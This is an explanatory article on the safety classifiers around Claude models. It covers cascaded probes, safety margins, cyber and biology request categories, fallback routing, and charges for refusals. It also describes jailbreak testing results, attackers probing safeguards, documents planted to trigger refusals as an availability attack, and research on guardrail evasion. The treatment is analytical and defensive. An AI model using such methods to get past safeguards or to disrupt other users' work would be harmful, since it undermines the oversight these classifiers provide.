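Suppose the probe gives the toxicology paper a score of +2, which leans toward blocking, and the classifier gives it −3, which leans toward allowing. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which converts to about 0.44. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the summary would go ahead. These scores and the threshold are invented, but the weights are from the paper. Combining the probe and the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

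The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so by the same formula 1,000 requests now take about 55 units of compute instead of 433. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. In December 2025 they ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, meaning it produced verdicts but did not act on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about 1 in 110 of those the probe escalated.

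| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per 100,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

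The classifiers clearly need less computing power than before. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they now use roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. The security result is less certain, because the last figure in that column represents a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that worked across the target questions on the two-stage system that had no probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

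How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's post reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when deployed, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the version without a probe. The post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including any that should have been refused.

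All of these rates are for classifiers that look for weapons content, so they don't indicate how the much broader classifiers on Fable 5 perform. Anthropic's posts on revising the Fable 5 classifiers describe a constitution and retraining, but don't specify whether the system uses probes or two stages.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had the main model, Claude, write a short hidden assessment of many conversations straight after answering, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Fable 5, these assessments identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The assessments inform later review and can't block an answer.

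### The safety margin

The cost formula applies to each request separately. A developer who expects attackers to disguise their requests has a further reason to set the threshold low. Suppose an obviously harmful request scores 0.9 and a good disguise lowers its score by 0.3. The disguised request scores 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 lets it through and a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

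This extra band of harmless requests is the *safety margin*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to react to requests it knows are probably benign. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledged that this would frustrate users. In return, it expects most jailbreaks to reach only harmless or ambiguous requests near the edge of the blocked area, not the dangerous ones further in.

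A developer can create a margin without changing the threshold by labelling borderline examples as "block" in the training data. Anthropic's diagrams show a boundary moving towards the harmless side, but the company doesn't give thresholds in its posts or explain which method moved the boundary.

Anthropic counts a block inside the margin as a false positive because the request is harmless, even though the classifier is working as its developers intended.

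### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic sorts requests into four categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It published the categories when it returned the model to service in July 2026, and warned that they might change.

| Category | Two examples | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing code that exploits a software flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
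| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow, apart from accidental blocks in the safety margin |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It involves many of the same steps as a real break-in but differs in who does it and with what authority. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things in the prohibited category, such as testing whether an attack can get past security software. It bans them because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do.

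The office manager's folder seems to be benign. Anthropic counts responding to security incidents, and even taking malicious software apart to see how it works, as benign uses, so summarising a consultant's report on a break-in should be acceptable. If the manager used Fable 5 and the report triggered a flag, the cause would be the margin or an error, not the policy.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories is hard to apply to finding software flaws. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but to let it find the rest. A classifier can detect a request to check code, but it can't easily predict whether the code contains a simple flaw or one that only top experts would spot.

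This boundary also shifts as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell as an example, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have received a serious rating, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic applies the same principle to its classifiers, it will have to keep updating them even if its policy stays the same.

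### The June 2026 revision of the cyber classifier

A classifier may start firing more or less often because the developer changed the *policy* (what it wants to block), the threshold, or the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A more discerning classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. A new policy changes which verdicts count as errors. For example, flagging a question about blood tests is correct under a policy that blocks all biology, but is a false positive under one that allows everyday health questions.

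The June revision followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and placed export controls on the model on June 12, three days after its release. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, it suspended the model for everyone.

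Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the report. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model was available again the next day. Anthropic says government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extraordinarily strong.

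Retraining moved the classifier's boundary so that it flags more harmless content. Anthropic didn't announce a new policy or threshold, and its categories, published after the revision, still list debugging as benign. A lower threshold would also have blocked more attacks and produced more false positives. The classifier became better at recognising one technique, and the 99% figure applies only to that technique. There is no evidence that the classifier became better at telling attackers from programmers in general.

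The revision also looks odd by the cost formula. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. If so, the miss had done very little harm, while the fix inconvenienced many programmers. But leaving the classifier alone might have kept the model unavailable to everyone, which the formula doesn't count because it covers only individual requests.

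### The August 2026 revision of the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier because Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise one would delay the release by weeks or months. Beneficial biology is hard to separate from harmful biology. Anthropic notes that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate toxic components of snake venom, and that producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

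For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described permitted uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Axios gave the same figure for Fable 5.1 in September, so both reports may describe the same improvement.

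Both the policy and the classifier's ability changed this time. Users can now ask about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology with far fewer fallbacks, and Anthropic says the classifier is better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use requests. Anthropic didn't publish the thresholds, so readers can't work out how much of the 85% came from each change. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish a miss rate.

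The policy on professional research hardly changed. Fable 5 still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic plans to serve researchers in those fields through trusted access.

### Rules that the operator can change

Users and app developers can't edit Anthropic's constitutions, which can frustrate people with unusual vocabularies. *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, in The Decoder, mentions a medical physicist who called Fable 5 unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in his work.

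Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, lets the *operator* (the company running the app) write the rules. Each check has an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, *Shieldstral*, 2026). A hospital could ask "Does this content help someone build a radiological weapon?" and later change the question without retraining the classifier.

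The model produces one raw score for "yes" and another for "no", and a standard formula turns them into a single number:

*s* = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 2, then *s* is about 0.27, below the default threshold of 0.5, so the text passes. An operator who worries more about misses than false positives can lower the threshold.

To prepare Shieldstral for rules it had never seen, the researchers trained it on about 54 million examples, many of them in contrasting pairs. A text about setting fire to a house where people are sleeping might appear once with a question about physical violence, where the correct answer is "yes", and again with a question about a related harm the text doesn't involve, where the correct answer is "no". To get both right, the model has to take account of the question as well as recognise that the text is unpleasant.

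Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% on 52 detailed categories that its developers designed separately from the training categories. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that the classifier catches. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model nearly seven times larger that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, scored 94.1%. In an earlier experiment with a different set of examples, a version trained only on public safety data scored 61.1%, and adding the generated contrasting examples raised this to 84.4%.

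These are good results for a small model, but a language model wrote the test examples, and the negative ones often describe another kind of harm. The test therefore measures how well the classifier tells one harm from another, such as kidnapping from assault, rather than how often it would flag ordinary hospital email.

Flexible rules also make whoever writes them responsible for what they cover. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another such classifier, notes that the classifier may label a danger as safe if the current policy doesn't cover it. An operator who writes a rule about weapons and forgets self-harm may get no protection against self-harm. Shieldstral suits a company that wants to moderate its own app, but letting Anthropic's customers rewrite the rules would create a security problem, because an attacker could sign up as a customer and remove the rule that was in the way. Anthropic's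 fixed rules are meant to apply even to malicious customers.

Mistral also offers a less flexible hosted service. Developers can set a separate threshold for each moderation category, and the service blocks a request that crosses one before it reaches the main model. They can make a category stricter or more lenient, but the thresholds don't let them redefine it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that developers who want their own rules have to run Shieldstral on their own hardware. Shieldstral may not yet be ready for the office manager's forty documents, since Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists reliability on longer documents as still in progress.

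## What happens when a classifier fires

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it, fall back to a less capable model, or pause the conversation and let the user decide what to do. It can also let the request through and record it for later review, which is the purpose of the hidden assessments that Claude writes after many conversations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

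Anthropic uses fallback for most flags on its strongest models, which means that another model answers the flagged request. It sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 is capable but can't give a malicious user as much biological help. Someone with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This works only if the substitute is safe enough for the kind of request flagged, so Anthropic decides where to send flagged requests separately for each model and each kind of harm.

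### Where Claude sends a flagged request

These were the routes in November 2026:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building large language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not given on the product page | Not given on the product page |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback |
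| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, with no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Stays on Opus 5 | Stays on Opus 5 | Blocked, with no fallback |

When a cyber classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, the request goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. This is presumably because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which might flag the request again.

Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are the exception to fallback. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks them outright, including requests to repeat the reasoning word for word. Users can still ask for an explanation, such as "why did you do that?" Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about Fable 5 and 5.1. The help page lists these attempts among the requests that fall back to an Opus model, but the developer documentation recommends no fallback and tells developers to change the prompt.

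The smaller models have fewer fallback options. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back only to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's servers offer no fallback for Haiku 5.5, so developers have to set up the retry in their own software.

### A flagged request in the app

Suppose the toxicology paper in the pharmacy employee's mailbox triggers the biology classifier on Opus 5.5. The app then reruns her request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. She sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. Opus 5's own safeguards could also block the request. If they do, she can edit her message and try again.

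A user can turn off the setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry on Opus 5.5 or choose to send it unchanged to a weaker model. This suits people who would rather wait than have a weaker model do the work. The classifiers still score every request when the setting is off. The setting's name is slightly misleading, since the trigger may be in an attachment rather than the message.

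### The same request through the API

Developers connect their own software to Claude through an *API*, an interface for sending requests and receiving responses. Automatic switching is off in the API until the developer configures it. Without it, a flagged request produces a refusal, which Anthropic sends as a normal response with the web's standard code for success. The response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped and usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category is empty if the refusal doesn't fit any of the named ones.

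Software that watches only for error codes will miss refusals. This also happens with large batches of requests, where a refused item comes back marked "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately, and to count how many a fallback model then answered.

A developer who wants fallback can let Anthropic choose the substitute for each category or name up to three models to try in order. Fallback happens only when a classifier refuses a request, not when the first model has a server error. If the substitute is overloaded, the user gets the refusal, along with a suggested model for the developer to try directly.

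*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when people tested Fable 5 through the API, it refused flagged questions unless the tester had enabled a fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry. A tester who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

A flag can also arrive after the model has started writing. What happens to the unfinished text depends on whether the app is *streaming*, which means displaying the words as the model produces them:

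| When the flag arrives | Fallback configured | No fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any output | The fallback model writes the whole answer | The app receives a refusal and no text |
| Midway, with streaming | The fallback model continues from the text already shown, with a marker at the boundary | The text stops, and Anthropic tells developers to discard it |
| Midway, without streaming | The API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again | Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output |

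In a streamed summary of the employee's thirty emails, Opus 5.5 might write about the first seventeen and Opus 5 about the rest. If the developer has configured no fallback and the app keeps the unfinished text, she may mistake a summary of seventeen emails for a summary of the whole week's. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) also warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that software can't read a tool call that breaks off in the middle, so developers have to remove the unfinished call before continuing.

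### Why one flag can affect a whole conversation

The toxicology paper stays in the context after the first flag, so a classifier may flag it again on the next turn, even if the employee has moved on to the staff rota. The app also keeps Opus 5 selected for the rest of the conversation unless she changes it.

The API has a similar effect, called *sticky routing*. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record of which model answered for about an hour. Later requests in that conversation go straight to that model if they have fallback enabled, which avoids an attempt that would predictably fail. To identify the conversation, the servers store a *hash*, a short code computed from its earlier text, rather than the messages themselves. A response that arrives by sticky routing has no marker for a change of model, because no model declined that turn, so the developer has to check the usage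 record to find out which model wrote it.

In guidance from 2025, Anthropic told developers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the refused turn. According to the current help pages for users, editing the previous message often helps. This makes sense if something the user typed triggered the classifier. But the employee typed only "Summarise this week's email", and rewording that won't change the paper's contents. She would do better to ask for a summary that leaves out attachments, provided the app then doesn't load them.

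Other sources of text are harder to avoid. If a note in memory triggered the classifier, the employee would have to delete the note. An ordinary user can't edit the developer's system prompt or a tool description. The notice doesn't identify the text that caused the flag, so she may have to guess which source it came from.

### A long agent task with a flagged web page

Suppose a company asks an agent running on Fable 5.1 to compare farm equipment suppliers overnight. At step 40 of 100, the agent opens a supplier's web page that explains in detail how a pesticide affects the nervous system. The page enters the context, and the biology classifier flags the next call.

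If the developer hasn't configured a fallback, the task may end there. A model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats a refusal as ordinary output by default. Unless the tester has configured retries, the agent stops at the refusal and the tool scores whatever the agent has done. A retry usually produces another refusal unless the context or the model changes.

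With fallback, Opus 5 takes over at step 41 and may do the remaining 60 steps, most of which have nothing to do with pesticides. Once the routing record expires, the API may try Fable 5.1 again, and another flag is likely if the page is still in the context. The company's employees are asleep and can't edit their instruction until morning, and that instruction never mentioned pesticides.

A refusal does less damage if a subagent opened the page. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent that receives the refusal moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. If the subagent reports just the supplier's prices, the main agent never receives the alarming passage. But the developer must enable fallback for each subagent's calls, since the main agent's setting doesn't carry over. One turn can also produce several refusals, so a limit of one retry per turn may be too low.

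Anthropic's *Fallback credit* warns that retrying from the start can repeat web searches and other server tool calls the agent had already finished, and incur charges for them again. Continuing from the unfinished response avoids this.

### What a flag costs

Anthropic's charge for a refusal depends on the category and on whether the model had started to write. If a flag arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for the input when the category is biology, building large language models, or extracting the model's reasoning, but doesn't charge when it is cyber. If the flag arrives after output has started, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far in every category.

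Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. If a classifier flags a 200,000-token context before any output, the refused attempt costs $0.80 for a biology flag and nothing for a cyber flag. The retry goes to a weaker model, Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for cyber. Both cost $5 per million input tokens, so either retry costs $1.00, slightly more than the same input on Opus 5.5.

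These figures assume that Anthropic has cached nothing from earlier calls. The third row of the table shows the much lower cost if the cache covers the entire context:

| Starting point, 200,000 tokens | Refused attempt: biology | Refused attempt: cyber | Retry | Total: biology | Total: cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, nothing cached | $0.80 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.80 | $1.00 |
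| Fable 5.2, nothing cached | $1.60 | $0 | $1.00 | $2.60 | $1.00 |
| Either model, everything cached | $0.04 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.14 | $0.10 |

The table leaves out the cost of the answer, which would be 2.5 cents for 1,000 tokens from Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The figures for Fable 5.2 use its current price of $8 per million input tokens and assume it follows Fable 5.1's billing rules, because the developer documentation doesn't yet mention Fable 5.2.

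The retry in the last row is cheap because of the *fallback credit*. Each model has its own cache, so a new model normally has to store the whole conversation again, which would cost $1.25 here. The credit reduces this to $0.10, which is what it would have cost if the conversation had been on the fallback model from the start. Anthropic applies the credit automatically when developers use its fallback tools. Developers who write their own retry have to send back a code from the refusal within five minutes to get the credit. Refusals from Haiku 5.5 carry no credit.

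A request can cost more when the classifier flags it late. An uncached attempt costs $0.84 if the cyber classifier stops Opus 5.5 after it has written 2,000 tokens, but nothing if the classifier stops it before the first word.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for the input if a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September it charged for these refusals in the three categories. Anthropic says this disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If refusals were free, an attacker could try thousands of wordings and pay only for those that got through. Anthropic says it chose these categories because its false positive rates are lowest there, and that the list may change as it continues to measure those rates.

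The obvious objection is that some users will be billed for refusals caused by the classifier's mistakes, even if those mistakes are rare. Osmani, a software engineer, published a list of harmless requests that had gone from Fable to Opus, including "What is a cell?", a question about nicotine withdrawal and a statistics calculator for clinical trials. The list appears to date from before the August retraining of the biology classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens now. The help pages include a request to report incorrect blocks but no mention of refunds for them.

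The charge is also a poorly targeted deterrent because it depends on prompt length. A refused attempt of 1,000 tokens on Opus 5.5 costs $0.004, so an attacker could make 200 of them for the price of one refusal on the 200,000-token context. Some attacks need long prompts, and attackers with little money may care about small sums, but the largest charge for a single mistaken refusal falls on someone who submits a lot of files. Charging only accounts with many flags would target repeated probing more directly, although an attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts.

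### Refusals caused by other people's documents

Anyone who controls a document may be able to cause a refusal for whoever opens it with an AI model. The author might do this by accident, as the consultant did by reprinting attack code in the incident report. Someone might also do it on purpose, to stop an AI model from reading a document or to interrupt an agent's work. Security engineers call the deliberate version an attack on *availability* because it keeps a service from working, even if it doesn't steal or change anything.

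Planting text to trigger a classifier differs from prompt injection because the text only has to get the request flagged, not change the main model's behavior. A model that is very good at ignoring planted instructions could still be unavailable to the user. If the flag falls in a category that Anthropic charges for, the user also pays for the refusal.

Teams that use AI to examine suspicious files are probably the most exposed, since attackers write much of what the AI reads. A person who asks for one summary can notice the refusal and open the document herself, but a program that processes thousands of files overnight may skip the flagged ones and record the job as complete.

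There is better public evidence about classifiers firing by accident than about attacks. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Code had switched away from Fable 5. The article presents this as an example of a switch on the first turn. The classifier may have fired on text about diseases that Claude Code had loaded with his project, or it may have misjudged his own words.

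Refusals can depend on text alone. For example, Anthropic's 2025 guidance included a fixed phrase that asked for nothing harmful but made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled a refusal.

Anthropic's help pages don't cover deliberately triggered flags. Fallback reduces the harm, because the user gets a weaker answer when they might have gotten none, but it doesn't help if the fallback model also blocks the document. Developers can also limit the effect by processing each document in a separate request. Then one flagged file doesn't affect the other thirty-nine in the office manager's folder, and a person can read the flagged one.

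### The dispute over invisible safeguards

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI models differently. The model still answered, but the safeguards made its answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page *system card*, a document about its safety and abilities, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

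Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work so underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research, which would increase its advantage over others.

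By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison, 2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. A classifier is harder to get around when an attacker can't tell that it has fired. Hiding the safeguards had therefore let Anthropic aim them more narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few false positives. The company now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

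Hidden safeguards can do harm even when false positives are rare, because each mistake can do more damage than one the user is told about. A user who receives a notice can try another model, report the error or treat the answer with more caution. Without a notice, a programmer might unknowingly build deliberately weakened advice into a product and spend days looking for the fault. Researchers comparing models couldn't tell a weak model from a restricted one. Users also had no practical way to check Anthropic's claim about false positives, since they didn't know when the safeguard had acted.

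Anthropic responded by sending flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice and giving API users a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The launch guide by Bricken and colleagues had no refusal category for this work, so Anthropic must have added the current one later.

The change addresses the complaint about secrecy but mostly does not address Ball and Howard's objections, because Anthropic still restricts this work for its customers.

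## Why the text alone does not settle intent

The toxicology paper in the pharmacy employee's mailbox explains how a pesticide poisons people, so a classifier that gives it a high score may have classified its content correctly. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on facts about her, such as her job and what she will do with the summary. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with penetration testing.

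Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct verdict *H* as

*H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*)

Here *T* is the text of the request, *I* is what the person intends, and *C* is the circumstances, such as the person's role, target and authorization. Schwarz uses the formula to describe the problem and doesn't estimate it from data. A classifier receives *T*, but it has information about *I* and *C* only if somebody has written it down.

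### Four kinds of missing context

The *operation* is what the user wants done with a text, such as summarising it, translating it, refuting it or carrying out its instructions. A classifier that receives the whole context can usually identify the operation, because the user has to tell the model what to do. The operation may be unclear when the user writes only "deal with this", or when the classifier scores a document separately from the request.

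In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show how much the requested operation can matter. They gave AI agents a web address and asked them either to use the page for a harmful task or to summarise its key points. Three commercial models opened the page for 21–44% of the harmful tasks and 93–99% of the summaries. The researchers also tested seven open models on harmful requests with parts replaced by neutral wording. Replacing the operation, such as "explain how to produce", changed how often the models opened the page by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the topic, such as a controlled drug. The agents' main models made these decisions, rather than separate classifiers, and the replacements sometimes made the requests less natural, but the wording of a request evidently contains usable information about the operation.

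The *origin* of a passage is its author and the route it arrived by. Software can often record the route, but it may not be able to identify who wrote the toxicology paper. If the employee pastes in a paragraph from somewhere else, the app has no record of where she got it.

*Authority* is permission to do the task. The context can contain a claim of permission or even a copy of a contract, but an attacker can fake either. *Owner-Harm* (2026) gives the example of an agent that forwards an email to an outside address. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the agent's owner trusts that address, which the email itself doesn't show. But a developer can sometimes fill this gap, for example with a list of trusted addresses from the owner.

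*Purpose* is what the person means to do with the result. Earlier messages may give clues, such as an hour spent preparing a lesson on poisoning, but a careful liar can write the same messages. No database records this purpose, and the person may not have decided yet.

Whether someone means well is also a separate question from whether they have permission. A student who breaks into a university server to warn the staff about a flaw means well but has no permission, while a hired tester with a signed contract may plan to sell what he finds.

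### The same document with different right answers

In each of these invented pairs, the document is the same in both cases but the right verdict differs:

| Document | Legitimate case | Harmful case | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes on a flaw in a company's login page | A tester hired by the company asks for code that exploits the flaw | Someone without permission sends the same request | Authority |
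| Source code of a malicious program | An incident responder asks which files the program changed | A criminal asks for a version that antivirus software won't detect | Operation |
| Source code of a malicious program | An incident responder asks how the program works | A criminal who wants to reuse it asks the same question | Purpose |

A good classifier can get the second pair right because the requests differ. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 allows users to study malware but not to develop, modify or debug it.

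A policy that defines prohibited activity by operation still rules out some defensive work. For example, an incident responder might need to repair a broken malware sample to watch it run on an isolated machine. The policy prohibits this because it counts as debugging malware.

In the login page and code explanation pairs, the classifier receives the same words from both people, so Anthropic has chosen which error to accept in each case. For now, it blocks penetration testing on Fable 5, including tests the owner has approved, but it lets the model explain malware to people who may want to reuse it.

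### Why no threshold can separate identical inputs

Let *x₁* and *x₂* be everything the classifier receives in two cases, including any files, labels and account details. If the inputs are identical, then

*x₁* = *x₂*, so *s*(*x₁*) = *s*(*x₂*).

If a harmful case and a legitimate one have the same text, a classifier that sees only the text gives them the same score. Any threshold then flags both or neither, so the classifier must get one wrong. A larger model or more training data doesn't change this.

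Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves this for decisions about authorization and extends it to classifiers that make random choices. Suppose a classifier allows the shared input with probability *p*. It is right with probability *p* in the authorised case and 1 − *p* in the unauthorised one. If the two cases are equally common, its expected accuracy is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

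Guessing therefore does no better than always giving the same answer.

Xiao illustrates the proof with 64 pairs of tasks in which an assistant summarises contact details. The task, the retrieved text and the proposed reply are identical within each pair, but a separate policy allows one summary and forbids the other. A rule that doesn't use the policy gets 64 of the 128 decisions right, while one that uses it gets all 128. These results follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they don't indicate how often real requests have this problem.

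The developer still has to choose between blocking legitimate users and letting attackers through. Let *q* be the share of people sending a given input who intend harm. The classifier can't distinguish the senders, so the most accurate score for that input is *q*. At the threshold of 0.01 from the earlier cost example, the system should block everyone if *q* is 0.02, including the 98% with legitimate reasons, and allow everyone if *q* is 0.005, including the attackers.

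*Owner-Harm* makes a related but slightly overstated claim that any classifier without information about the owner will miss some harmful actions. A classifier that blocks every action misses none, though it also blocks all the legitimate ones. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) more accurately describes the problem as a forced choice between blocking too much and blocking too little.

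That paper uses the argument against relying on content filters alone. The argument works when the missing fact is the only difference, but it doesn't show that text is useless in general. Many attackers ask for things that no legitimate user would, and many harmless users leave plenty of evidence of what they are doing, all of which a classifier can use.

Adding a reliable record of permission makes the inputs different, so the proof no longer applies, but the classifier can still misjudge the record. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails (automated checks on a model's actions) honour authorization. One setup based on Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, blocked every forbidden effect but rejected some lawful requests in every run. The paper recommends that developers keep a fixed set of lawful requests, such as routine refunds, and check after every change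 that the guardrail still allows them.

### Using harmful words and mentioning them

Philosophers and linguists distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them. Someone who calls a group of people stupid uses an insult to attack them. A moderator who writes "I deleted the comment calling them stupid" mentions the same insult without attacking anyone.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to automated moderation. *Counterspeech*, which is speech that answers hateful or false claims, often has to repeat them. The paper studies mentions that attribute words to someone else and mentions that discuss the words themselves. It finds that systems that fail to distinguish use from mention censor counterspeech, and that teaching them the distinction helps. It also cites earlier research that found mentions of toxic phrases among the false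 positives, including a sentence much like the moderator's. Meta has published advice on writing counterspeech so that its systems don't mistake it for hate speech, which leaves some of the work to the people answering the abuse.

Xiao found a similar problem with permitted quotation. The study tested DonkeyRail, a simple classifier that compares an AI model's reply with the documents it retrieved and flags a reply that overlaps with them too much. The aim is to catch malicious instructions that copy themselves from one email to the next. Xiao gave two OpenAI models harmless emails to work with, and asked for replies of four kinds:

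| What the user asked for | Replies flagged, GPT-6 Luna | Replies flagged, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary acknowledgment | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| A word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| A paraphrase | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Reuse of a full template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Luna often failed to reproduce the text it was supposed to quote, but DonkeyRail flagged every reply from either model that contained the complete quotation or template. DonkeyRail is unusually crude because it measures only overlap, and a classifier based on a language model could take the request into account. Still, the experiment clearly shows that overlap, which often accompanies harm, can occur without it.

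Quoting harmful text doesn't always make it safe. An insult loses much of its force when a writer quotes it to condemn it, but instructions for making a poison work just as well when quoted. If a user asks a model to rebut an extremist's bomb-making manual and the model reprints the manual, the rebuttal doesn't undo the damage. A developer can therefore be much more lenient with quoted hate speech than with quoted weapons instructions. The disagreement over whether translating hate speech is harmful, which affected how Chu and colleagues counted their results, is partly about how far that leniency should go.

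Summaries of dangerous documents fall in between. A summary of the toxicology paper could mention that the pesticide affects the nervous system and leave out the doses.

### What better training data can fix

Some classifiers flag harmless requests because they learned from their training data to recognise a topic. Nawal and colleagues tested this with a probe on the main model's activations that was meant to flag when an agent was about to open a web page for a harmful task.

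The researchers first trained the probe to distinguish harmful requests from neutral versions. The neutral versions left out the harmful topic as well as the harmful operation, so the probe could do well by detecting the topic alone. In the six models they tested, it scored a harmful request higher than a neutral one about 97–99% of the time.

A harder test used a language model to rewrite each of 296 harmful tasks as a harmless request on the same topic, with a protective, educational, fact-checking or counter-messaging goal. The web address stayed the same. At its original threshold, the probe flagged 91–100% of these harmless requests, depending on the model.

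Raising the original probe's threshold to get a 5% false positive rate would have left it catching only between 19% and 86% of the harmful cases. After the researchers retrained it with the new harmless requests as hard negatives, it caught at least 98.7% at the same false positive rate.

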